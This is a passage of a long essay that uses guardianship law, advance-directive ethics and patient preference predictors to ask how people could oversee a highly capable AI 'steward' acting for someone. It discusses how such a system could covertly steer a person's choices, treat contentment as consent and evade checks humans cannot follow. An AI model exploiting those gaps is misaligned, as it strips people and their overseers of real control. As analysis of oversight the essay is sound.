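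1. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that count in law. Everyone has it equally.
2. Mental capacity is skill at making decisions. People differ in it, and it varies with their surroundings.
3. Taking away someone's legal capacity because she lacks mental capacity is discrimination, because in practice states do this to people with disabilities.
4. So if someone has trouble deciding, the state should help her to decide and not let another person decide instead.

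Someone she trusts might explain her options, find out what she wants and help the bank understand her, but she makes the decision. If nobody can find out what she wants after serious efforts, others must act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on their view of her interests. A steward that followed this model would be more like Agnes's interpreter than her guardian.

An obvious objection is that the "best interpretation" of a person's will looks very much like substituted judgement, with the same lack of evidence, when the person, like Saikewicz, has never expressed a view on anything like the choice at hand. A person's will and preferences can also conflict. A woman with severe anorexia may want to live and refuse to eat, and telling her supporters to respect both doesn't help them. In 2015 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating an incapable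 person's wishes as decisive unless there was good reason not to, partly to reflect the convention. Jackson thought people would then simply argue about what counted as a good reason. Series (2016) notes in *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions* that Jackson gave Mr B's wishes significant weight under the existing law.

The most important objection for AI is that a supporter who explains the options can also shape the answer, and the decision will still look like the person's own. A guardian at least has to defend the decision as his. Given how persuasive even present chatbots are, a steward that was officially only helping Agnes to decide might have more control over her life than a deputy does, and nobody would be reviewing how it used that control.

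Recent statutes combine the approaches. Ireland's 2015 Act, which came into force in 2023, replaced wardship with several levels of help. An assistant can help someone understand and express a choice, or a co-decision-maker can decide jointly with her. If neither is enough, a court can appoint a representative, who decides for her but must give effect to her will and preferences as far as practicable. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission published a model guardianship act in 2017 that individual states can adopt. Under it, a court may appoint a guardian only if someone can't meet her essential needs even with supportive services, technological assistance or supported decision-making, and no less restrictive option would work. The guardian must decide as she would have, unless this would unreasonably harm or endanger her. So if a steward could explain Agnes's affairs well enough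 for her to manage them, that would be a reason not to put anyone in charge of her.

### Contentment as consent

In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court reconsidered what legal effect the feelings of a person without capacity can have. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to deprive anyone of liberty without a proper legal procedure and access to a court. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the court had considered three people with disabilities who lived under close supervision, one of them happily, with a foster mother. The majority held that all three were deprived of their liberty because they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, and that their lack of objection made no difference. "A gilded cage is still a cage," Lady Hale wrote. The same worry is behind Price and Vold's well-curated zoo.

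Seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled that decision in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Someone without legal capacity can now give "valid consent" to confinement if she has enough basic awareness of how she lives to know and communicate whether she is happy with it. Courts must also look at her whole situation, including whether she objects, how ordinary her home is and what the restrictions are for. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt, according to the paragraphs reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*. This kind of consent bears only on whether she is deprived of liberty in the first place and doesn't waive her rights.

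There is a good case for the ruling. A woman who is happy in an ordinary home with someone she loves isn't much like a prisoner, and it seems disrespectful to ignore what she thinks of her own life. But the old test guaranteed that an outsider would look at her case. According to the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*, health workers had relied on it to judge when the legal safeguards should apply. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities involved in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Jackson used Mr B's feelings to protect him from surgery, whereas under the new test a person's contentment can remove a protection she used to have.

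The ruling will probably stand for some time because, as the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers explain, it didn't determine any individual's rights, so nobody can appeal it to the European Court of Human Rights. Lower courts are still working out how to apply it. In October, a court treated a person's objections to an early evening curfew as "compelling" evidence that they were deprived of liberty, according to Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (2026). Its author also complains that it is often hard to tell how judges reach these decisions. The first detailed ruling on hospital treatment came only in November and is described in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026).

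Article 5 concerns physical confinement, so it would not cover most of what the steward does. But if a similar rule applied to any arrangement that people can't understand, the reviews would stop once Agnes grew content with the village, because her contentment would count as consent. That would be a bad rule for a helper that is very good at making people content. An objection from Agnes would be an excellent reason to start a review, but reviews shouldn't depend on her objecting.

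### What a guardian may not do

English law limits and supervises guardians rather than relying on their good intentions. Anyone acting for another person under the 2005 Act must first consider whether a less restrictive option would be equally effective. The Court of Protection, which hears these cases, should make a decision itself in preference to appointing a deputy. If it does appoint one, it should keep the deputy's powers as narrow and brief as reasonably practicable. It can require the deputy to give financial security and report to an official called the Public Guardian, and it can dismiss a deputy who exceeds his authority or acts against the person's best interests.

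The Act has no general rule on conflicts of interest, but several provisions serve a similar purpose. A deputy can't make the person's will. An attorney, whom the person chose while she still had capacity, can give himself gifts from her money only if they are of reasonable value and mark occasions such as birthdays. If a patient has no family or friends to consult, the health service must normally instruct an independent advocate before giving her serious medical treatment.

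Some of these rules would exclude Agnes's steward. Deputies and attorneys must be adult humans, though a trust corporation may handle property. No one can give an attorney the power to choose a successor, so even if an AI could hold the post, it couldn't transfer Agnes's care to a newer system.

The Act also lists decisions that nobody can make for another person, including voting and consenting to marriage, sex or a child's adoption. Even a daughter who knows exactly how her father would vote can't vote for him if he is unable to do it himself. This is probably because these acts only have a point if the person does them personally. If so, a steward's greater knowledge would be no reason to remove any of these decisions from the list.

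The Act is stricter about medical research than about treatment. Researchers may not do anything to a person without capacity if she appears to object, unless they are protecting her from harm or reducing her pain. If she shows in any way that she wants to withdraw, they must withdraw her without delay, although treatment she is already receiving may continue if stopping it would put her at significant risk. To everyone except the steward, the nameless good looks more like an experiment than a treatment, because no human has any experience of it. Under the research rules, any sign of reluctance from Agnes would normally be enough to stop it.

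### When everyone is a ward

All these checks assume that someone other than the guardian understands the situation. Jackson could decide about Mr B without being a surgeon because he could follow what the doctors told him. One explained what amputation involved, and another admitted that he was torn. A judge who visited Agnes's village would see what Agnes sees. The table compares an ordinary case with one in which no human understands the outcome.

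| Check | An ordinary ward | Everyone is a ward |
|---|---|---|
| Testing capacity | The assessor understands the information and can see whether the ward does | Nobody can say what she has missed |
| Judging her best interests | Independent experts can disagree with the guardian | Only the steward can describe the benefit |
| Finding a less restrictive way | The court can compare the alternatives | The steward supplies the list of alternatives |
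| Reading the guardian's reports | An official can notice what looks wrong | An official can check only the parts people can follow |
| Keeping the guardian within his powers | The court compares what he did with its order | The court can still do this if the order uses terms people understand |
| Hearing objections | Anyone can ask the ward | Anyone can still ask her |

The last two checks still work, so guardianship law would remain useful. A court could forbid the steward from altering anyone's memory, or require it to stop when a villager objects, and could enforce either order without knowing what a thriving village now looks like. For the cure, nearly every check still works, because a judge can see that Agnes is holding a cup. But no human court could decide whether the village or the nameless good was in her best interests. A second AI could perhaps judge that, but people would need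 some way to check the second AI.

The judge is also Agnes's equal because anyone who sits in the Court of Protection may have a stroke next year and become the subject of its orders. The same is true of the deputies and the legislators, so they all have a personal reason to want fair rules and careful guardians. The steward has no such reason, however well it means, because it will never be in Agnes's position.

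American law has treated whole peoples as wards. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Cherokee asked the US Supreme Court to stop Georgia from imposing its laws on their land. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that their relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to his guardian, and the Court held that they were not a foreign state and so could not bring the case. The case shows that calling a government a guardian gives its wards little protection when the only court they can go to is the government's own. But the Cherokee understood what was happening to them, so we can't learn from the case how to act for people who don't.

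Guardianship law also treats incapacity as a fact about the ward. English law requires the cause to lie in her mind or brain, and whoever decides for her must consider whether she will recover, but Agnes has nothing to recover from. The UN convention fits her case better on this point, because its preamble describes disability as resulting from the interaction between people's impairments and the barriers around them. Agnes has no impairment, but her surroundings are a barrier in much the way Wikler described, and the steward largely controls those surroundings in her village.

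The duty to take all practicable steps to help someone decide would be very demanding for a helper as capable as the steward, because the more it can do, the longer it will take to try everything. A social worker with limited time and materials soon runs out of things to try. The steward could work for years on explanations, models and guided visits designed for Agnes alone, and could slow the changes to the village until she caught up.

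## Earlier wishes, present interests and the accuracy of those who decide

Patient explanation cannot restore understanding to someone with advanced dementia. Her family may remember what she wanted while she could still understand, but she may now seem to want something different. Philosophers have studied this conflict more closely than any other real case of lost understanding.

### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in what looked like random order, and didn't seem to remember people's names. Matilda Carter (2022) recounts in *Advance Directives* that Firlik described her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known, though he hadn't expected such a life to be a good one.

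In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed an advance directive years earlier, refusing all life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. An advance directive sets out how doctors should treat someone once she can't decide for herself. In his example, Margo now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

The orthodox legal view is that doctors should follow the directive. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* points out that lawyers first developed directives for conditions such as permanent unconsciousness. An unconscious patient has no new interests that could conflict with the directive, but Margo has an interest in her painting.

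### Dworkin's case for the earlier Margo

Dworkin argued that following the directive would be better for Margo. He contrasted her critical interests, in making a success of her life, with her interests in things she simply enjoys. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* gives the example of a casual golfer. People who don't enjoy golf aren't making a mistake, but someone who loses her health or autonomy is worse off even if she doesn't mind.

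1. Critical interests generally matter more than interests in enjoyment.
2. Margo formed her critical interests while she was competent, and she can't form new ones.
3. They concern her life as a whole, including how it ends, so what happens now can still advance or damage them.
4. She judged that ending her life in dementia would spoil it.
5. So it is better for her, overall, if doctors don't treat the pneumonia.

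He also thought her autonomy required it. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asked why we let people make decisions that are bad for them. The reason can't just be that they know their own interests best, because we also let people smoke when they agree that they shouldn't. He concluded that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions.

1. A person has a right to autonomy if she can direct her life by a reasonably coherent set of values.
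2. Margo could do this when she signed the directive, and she didn't change her mind while she still could.
3. She can't do it now, so nothing she wants now cancels the directive.
4. So respect for her autonomy requires doctors to follow it.

To defend the claim that her present wishes can't cancel the directive, Dworkin imagined a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. Dworkin thought that if the man later pleads for blood with a clear mind, doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has deranged him when he pleads, a transfusion would violate his autonomy. Dworkin explained the difference by arguing that only someone still in charge of his life can revoke his earlier decision. Regret can't explain it, because doctors expect him to regret the transfusion in both cases.

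The example is persuasive partly because the Witness, unlike Margo, will recover and live with the result. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only the desires she still has. A sleeping Witness still objects to blood, since he would say so if we woke him, but Margo may no longer object to living with dementia. Dworkin also assumed that she is still the person who signed the directive, and accepted that much of his argument would fail if she weren't.

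### Dresser's case for the present Margo

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser thinks doctors should sometimes disregard such a directive. As Dresser (1995) argues in *Dworkin on Dementia*, this applies when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Her position, including points she made later, amounts to something like this:

1. A decision about Margo's pneumonia can affect only her present and future.
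2. She enjoys her life, and antibiotics would let it continue at little cost to her.
3. People who write directives are often poorly informed and bad at predicting what life with dementia will be like.
4. So her present interests can outweigh what she once wrote.

In the slides *Advance Care Planning*, Dresser also warns of discrimination against the later self. A healthy person's fear of disability can determine what happens to someone who lives with it. In *Dementia Disability and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) counts our duties to people with disabilities among the reasons to limit what directives can do.

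Dworkin could reply that Margo's directive need not have rested on a prediction. A professor who dreads becoming cheerful and vacant hasn't made a mistake if that is what she becomes. This seems right, but it defends only directives signed for that kind of reason. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be frightened every day, she was wrong about the facts, and her reason for the directive no longer holds. Doctors would need to know why she signed it, and many people don't write that down.

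Even the professor's case is open to doubt. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins rejects the view that past desires can make it best for such patients to die, partly because she doubts that the shape of a whole life contributes to well-being in the way the argument requires.

### What Margo may still value

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska challenged Dworkin's assumption that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests and have no capacity for autonomy. She noted that his idea of autonomy combines holding values with being able to act on them, and that Alzheimer's often destroys the ability to act on values before the ability to hold them. For instance, a woman may still believe that helping others is good but forget within minutes whom she was helping.

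1. Autonomy begins with valuing things. Working out how to act on one's values is a task that others can help with.
2. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still value things, even though they can't plan.
3. Interests that come from what a person values have authority over how others should treat her.
4. So these patients' present values should guide their care, even where their earlier wishes conflict with them.

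Respecting a patient's values can still mean refusing a request. In one of Jaworska's examples, a person with dementia badly wants a new truck and doesn't realise that buying it would threaten his grandchildren's financial security, which he also cares about. If nobody can talk him out of it, a trustee can refuse to release the money on the basis of the patient's own values.

It can be hard to tell whether someone values a thing or only enjoys it. If Margo would be ashamed of a careless picture, or would think it a loss to stop caring about painting, she probably values it. If she only likes the feel of the brush, Jaworska's argument doesn't cover her, and Dworkin's conclusion could still apply. Firlik's description of her fits both possibilities. For people who clearly still value things, Jaworska's view seems the most convincing, because it explains why what they care about should still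 count even when they are confused about how to get it.

Members of the public don't seem to follow any of these philosophers. *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* summarises a survey experiment in which Lauren Nicholas, Kenneth Langa and two colleagues described elderly hospital patients to respondents, varying whether the patient had dementia and what the patient had asked for. Respondents were more willing to override a request for life-extending treatment and choose comfort care if the patient had dementia. Dworkin would have followed the request, and Dresser would usually have approved the treatment too, if the patient was enjoying life and the treatment wasn't a great burden. When the patient's wishes were unclear, respondents tended to choose what they would want for themselves.

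### How well relatives predict

Lawyers and doctors usually turn to relatives on the assumption that relatives know what the patient would choose. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies that tested this. Patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and their surrogates (relatives, or people the patients had chosen) tried to predict the answers. The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

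A person deciding for a patient can be this accurate without knowing anything about the patient. If 70 per cent of patients would refuse a ventilator after a severe stroke, a stranger who answered "refuse" for everyone would be right 70 per cent of the time.

Agreement between patients and surrogates also varies widely around the average. It ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71, in the studies of planning for cognitive decline reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*. In one of these studies, 60 surrogates predicted what the patient would want if permanently confused, and their accuracy ranged from 17 to 97 per cent across scenarios. They did better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher, so conversation may sometimes help. But according to *I Wish I Knew*, ordinary conversations about end-of-life wishes may only make surrogates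 less likely to admit they don't know.

In *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, David Wendler, one of the 2006 reviewers, said that surrogates were least accurate in scenarios that radically changed the patient's mental state. People were also unsure what they would want in those scenarios. The studies compared surrogates' predictions with answers patients gave while healthy enough to answer, and those answers may change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A surrogate could therefore predict a patient's answer perfectly and still be wrong about what she would want when she fell ill.

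### From statistics to a digital twin

In 2014 Wendler and another bioethicist, Annette Rid, proposed a statistical alternative. Their patient preference predictor would use large surveys that asked people about their background, health and attitudes, and what treatment they would want in various situations. When a patient couldn't speak for herself, doctors could use the predictor to estimate what people like her would choose. The idea goes back to 2007, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*.

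Critics objected that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values, not on what other people of her age or race prefer. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalised version. They would further train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on the patient's own emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. They compared the result to a digital psychological twin. The group was still working on a prototype when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

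Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) tested simpler systems in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to appear in health records, and a third added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. But according to the podcast Code & Cure, age and sex predicted the answers better than personal values did, so the critics' complaint about the original predictor applies here too.

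Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, showed the language model GPT-4 some of a cancer patient's choices between treatments and asked it to predict the rest. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), Cheng and colleagues did the same with offers of a kidney for transplant. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) concerns moral judgements about which of two other people should receive a kidney. It reports that giving language models examples of a person's decisions barely improved their predictions, while a small neural network fitted to the same examples did well.

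| Who or what made the prediction | What it predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human surrogates (Shalowitz and colleagues) | Treatment choices in imagined illnesses | 68% |
| Statistical models (Starke and colleagues) | Whether someone wants resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4 (Cheng and colleagues) | Cancer treatment choices, after 28 examples | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 (Cheng and colleagues) | Kidney offers, after 5 examples | 80.0% |
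| Small neural network (*Who Gets the Kidney?*) | Who should get a kidney, after 20 examples | 82.4% |

The rows can't be ranked against one another, because some questions are easier to predict than others. Both GPT-4 studies also used artificial patients, generated from real patients' answers, and their answers may well be more regular than those of real people. But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind the models of late 2026, so these figures probably understate what a new system could do.

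Earp and colleagues are most hopeful about a study that built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations scored about 85 per cent on a survey of attitudes, which they compare favourably with human surrogates. But that score is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, a simulation with that score matches only 68 per cent of their answers (0.85 × 0.80), the same figure as for human surrogates. Answers about politics and treatment aren't really comparable, but the advantage over a spouse is much less clear than 85 against 68 suggests. More personal detail may not help either, since *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) finds that richer descriptions of a person don't make language models faithful to that individual.

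No study can test a predictor directly on the patients it is meant for. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes plans for a hospital trial in which researchers could check a prediction only if the patient recovered enough to answer. Earp and colleagues admit that even then, the illness might have changed what the patient wants.

### Matching a choice and respecting it

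If predictors improved until they were right 95 per cent of the time, doctors who followed them would nearly always give patients the treatment they would have chosen, but the patients would not have made the choice themselves. A predictor helps only to establish what the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this question of fact from the other part of substituted judgement, the moral claim that others should act on the answer.

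Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who both worked on the Swiss predictor, have argued that a decision can match the patient's by chance, and that respecting the patient means understanding and applying her reasons. If a model recommends resuscitating a man because most men of sixty want it, nobody has considered what he thought about it. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment in a coma, even if we don't know exactly why. This is a good reply when someone has to decide quickly, because getting the patient's wishes wrong would hardly respect him more. But it treats the prediction as evidence of what he wants, not as a decision.

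Which wishes the predictor is meant to identify also matters. Earp and colleagues want it to identify treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, so it shouldn't reject a drip just because she was terrified of needles. Enoch would agree about a patient who is unconscious. But the usual tests compare predictions with the choices people say they would make, so if she had said she would refuse the drip out of fear, recommending it would count as an error.

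*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient has left evidence of her wishes, people can read it for themselves, and if she hasn't, a personalised model has nothing personal to go on. An example that Earp and colleagues quote suggests a partial answer. In June 1990 John emailed his friend Jack, whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive in that state himself. John's family might never find that email among thousands of others. If a model found it, they could decide for themselves how much a sad remark from decades ago should count.

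A person can also turn a prediction into her own decision. In a proposal that Earp and colleagues welcome, the system would draft an advance directive while she was well, and she would correct it. She could also ask doctors to consult the system if she ever lost capacity. They would then be following her decision to use the system, though she might not have decided on the treatment itself.

Relatives see their role as more than predicting what the patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea of predictors, but many thought that surrogates should decide how to use them. The other five wouldn't use one because they had decided by what was best for the patient, not by what she would have chosen. Someone who sits with a patient every day may notice that she is in pain or has started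 to enjoy the radio, neither of which would appear in even a perfect record of her old opinions.

### Wishes formed for another world

Dworkin and Dresser would disagree much less about Agnes, because her world has changed but she is still competent. If she grew fond of the new village and stopped wanting the old one back, Dresser would go by her present interests. Dworkin would too, because Agnes, like the clear-minded Witness, can revoke her earlier decisions. If she still objects to the village, the steward can't use Dworkin's argument to overrule her in the name of her earlier self, because that argument applies only to people who can no longer run their lives.

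Jaworska's view suggests a better role for the steward. Agnes has kept her values but lost some of her ability to act on them, since she can't plan around neighbours she doesn't understand. The steward could plan for her. But the trustee who refuses to pay for the truck can point to the grandchildren, and their grandfather still knows what it would mean for them to go short. The steward can't show Agnes anything similar in the village and can only tell her that the changes serve what she values.

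Agnes's earlier wishes are also a weaker guide than Margo's directive. Margo was writing about dementia, which she could have read about or seen in a relative, whereas Agnes asked the steward to keep the village alive when she assumed a living village had a school. Dworkin conceded that people aren't the best judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered. He thought we should follow their directives anyway, because a directive can express a view of the whole life someone wants to have led. Agnes's wish might express such a view if she had built her life around the village. But if she had once written "never let the school close" and the village now had no children, keeping the empty school open probably wouldn't fulfil her wish, even though it would follow her words.

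A predictor trained on her letters would have the same problem, however accurate it was about ordinary choices. Every test described above compared a prediction with a person's answer or, in the GPT-4 studies, with an answer generated from people's answers. Someone could have tested the steward's guesses about the village by describing possible changes to Agnes beforehand and asking which she would accept, but no such test is possible for the nameless good, because nobody can put the question to her. The steward might have predicted her choices about medicines and holidays correctly for twenty years, but those were all choices between things she understood.

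## Checking what one cannot follow, and the cost of allowing only what one can

One way to protect Agnes is to let the steward do only what people can understand. She would never have to live in a village she couldn't recognise or decide about a good that nobody could describe to her. But she probably wouldn't have the use of her hands, since no physician can explain the injections. Conitzer explores what people would lose under such limits by imagining that ants had found a way to make humans serve them according to the ants' own concepts.

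### Humans in the service of ants

Seven short memoirs by these humans describe how the arrangement might have gone. In the first, the humans only build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. The ants get devoted help with everything they know to want. But the humans never study disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans have no idea what to do and keep building bridges.

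The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and killing an anteater near a colony gives them deep satisfaction, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them beside the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first. If the ants understood this, they would rather have no humans at all. But nobody could explain an anteater farm to an ant, even afterwards, whereas people often tell such stories about AI as if we would later see the flaw and regret missing it.

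The next three arrangements seem designed to keep the humans' knowledge and rule out the farms. In the first, humans may study what they like in their spare time but must go on helping in the old ways. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants but can't act on the discovery, and the colonies collapse. In the second, they may only give the ants information. They can tell an ant where food is, but they can't explain infection to it, and an ant that knows where a predator is might still not escape. In the third, they may act on what they know, but only in ways that ants recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colonies, which helps for a while, but they may not develop an antifungal drug.

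In the sixth memoir, the ant hill and other features of the ants' surroundings are sacred, and humans may change anything else. Humans fill other planets with laboratories that protect the ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing of the sun. The ants are very safe, but they can never leave Earth, even if they would have accepted slightly different hills to do so.

The last memoir is by an engineer who works for the council that guesses what ants would want if they understood. After some controversy, the council has decided that certain ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. This arrangement rules out the least, but no ant can correct the council. Conitzer suspects the council might end up maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, which would mean following its own view of what is good for them.

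The table applies these rules to Agnes's steward.

| Rule | The cure | The village | The nameless good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do only familiar tasks | Forbidden | It may mend roofs and drive the school bus | Forbidden |
| Only inform | Possible, if doctors will follow a recipe they can't explain | Possible as far as the villagers can act on its advice | Impossible |
| Act only in recognisable ways | Depends on how we describe the act | It may recruit a teacher | Forbidden |
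| Leave certain things unchanged | Allowed | It must keep the school if the school is on the list | Allowed if it affects nothing on the list |
| Do what she would want if she understood | Allowed | Allowed if it interprets her correctly | Allowed if the question has an answer |

The second row gives a better result for Agnes than for the ants, because people can follow instructions without knowing why they work. The result in the third row depends heavily on wording, since nobody could recognise what the injection does to Agnes's nerves, although anyone could recognise that it is an injection. Conitzer also doubts that the rule would stop abuses, since humans could recognisably steer ants towards an anteater and then enjoy killing it.

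He accepts that we might settle for one of the stricter arrangements, provided we admit what we are giving up. This is reasonable, since people have always lived with diseases nobody could cure. But people like Agnes would bear most of the loss, and healthy people find it easier to give up cures that no one understands.

### How far above us AI might be

The comparison with ants assumes an enormous gap, and Conitzer suspects that many researchers who try to align AI with human wishes have a smaller one in mind. They may expect AI to surpass us in everything, but by little enough that with effort and help we could still weigh in usefully on its decisions. He finds this hard to believe, because humans appeared only recently and it would be surprising if we were already close to the limit of intelligence. He also points out that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory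 a century after it was developed.

He thinks it more realistic that AI will be vastly better than us at some things, such as engineering, but understand the world less well in other ways. Or it might surpass us intellectually but be unable to know what it is like to be human. Agnes would then know something that her steward needed and couldn't find out for itself. Another possibility he raises, that AI will imitate us well but make no real conceptual breakthroughs, looks much less likely after the mathematics of 2026.

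The quantum example also counts a little against his pessimism. Physicists who lack an intuitive grasp of the theory can still test its predictions, while no ant could test a human theory. Even if the gap between us and AI is very large, we may be able to check some things we can't follow.

### Seventeen million lines

In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, states that the important zeros of a certain function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published a four-page note and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Reading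 one line every two seconds for eight hours a day, a person would need more than three years to finish it.

The people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had carefully vetted the wording.
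2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had run it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several separately written programs confirmed that every step follows the rules of logic.

The length of the proof hardly matters for the fourth point, because a program can check each step against fixed rules, which doesn't require understanding the overall argument. One such program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The programs can have bugs, and AI had helped people find several earlier in the year. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that running several checkers protects against this, since a bug in one probably won't be in the others.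 He had also just written a checker with a mathematical proof of its reliability.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic and Claude posted a shorter version of 76,000 lines. A draft guide described by Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians were certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they knew why, though they may well come to understand the proof. Human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker result, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports.

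De Toffoli and Duede think this certainty is worth little. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can grasp and share, and they value proofs because anyone can in principle check one without taking another person's word for it. The first point is a fair complaint about what mathematicians have gained so far, but it gives no reason to doubt the result. Lean does fairly well on the second, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check without trusting Alpöge or Claude. Agnes has no such way to check her steward's report on the village.

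### Why "this is good for her" is harder to check

Lean can show that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to make sure that the statement means what they think it does. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the same statement about "natural numbers" is false.

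Experts can spot this at once because the statement is two lines long, but other statements rest on many more definitions. An AI system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famously enormous theorem, but the meaning of its version depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

The Riemann hypothesis was therefore an unusually good case for checking what one cannot follow. Its statement is short and exact, and mathematicians agree on what it means. "This is good for Agnes" is short but inexact, and philosophers disagree about whether it concerns her feelings, her desires or something else. Suppose the steward offered a computer-checked proof that the village is thriving. The steward would first have to define "thriving", perhaps in thousands of lines about what her neighbours now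 do. Even if the proof were flawless, Agnes could still say that the definition wasn't what she had meant. The same difficulty arises when her wish no longer fits the world.

A proof also establishes only what follows from its assumptions. To find out whether Agnes's nerves have healed, someone has to examine her. The prediction "In a year, Agnes will be able to pick up a cup without help" is nearly as clear as a theorem, and anyone can check it by watching her try. It is much harder to check that nothing else has gone wrong, because no list of possible harms is complete.

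### Partial substitutes

Doctors often rely on visible effects, because a clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how. The steward designed Agnes's injections for her alone, so nobody can test them on other patients, but independent experts could test the steward's personal cures as a group. If 300 patients each received their own cure and none suffered serious harm, the experts could be fairly confident that the rate of such harm was below about 1 per cent. They would still miss harm that took twenty years to appear. In the village case, they could count how many people come when a neighbour calls for help, but they couldn't tell from this whether it was what Agnes cared about. They would have nothing to count in the case of the nameless good.

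A second AI might understand what the experts can't. If it missed one in ten of the steward's mistakes, and a third AI also missed one in ten, the two together would miss only one in a hundred, provided their errors were unrelated. If both had learned from the same material, they might miss the same mistakes, and the third AI would add nothing. Lean's checkers apply rules that people agree on, but there would be no such rules for settling a disagreement between two AIs about the village, so Agnes would have to decide which to believe.

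Trust law has long dealt with people who depend on someone more expert than they are. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the terms of a young woman's trust excused the trustees from liability for any loss unless they had committed actual fraud. The English Court of Appeal held that the clause protected them even from liability for gross negligence. But Lord Justice Millett added that trustees have some duties that no document can remove, including a duty to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries. He wrote that "if the beneficiaries have no rights enforceable against the trustees there are no trusts."

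Beneficiaries need information to enforce their rights. In *Schmidt v Rosewood Trust* (2003), a son asked to see documents about trusts connected with his late father. The Privy Council, on appeal from the Isle of Man, held that nobody has an automatic right to such documents. A court can order trustees to disclose them as part of its general power to supervise trusts, and it must weigh the interests of everyone involved.

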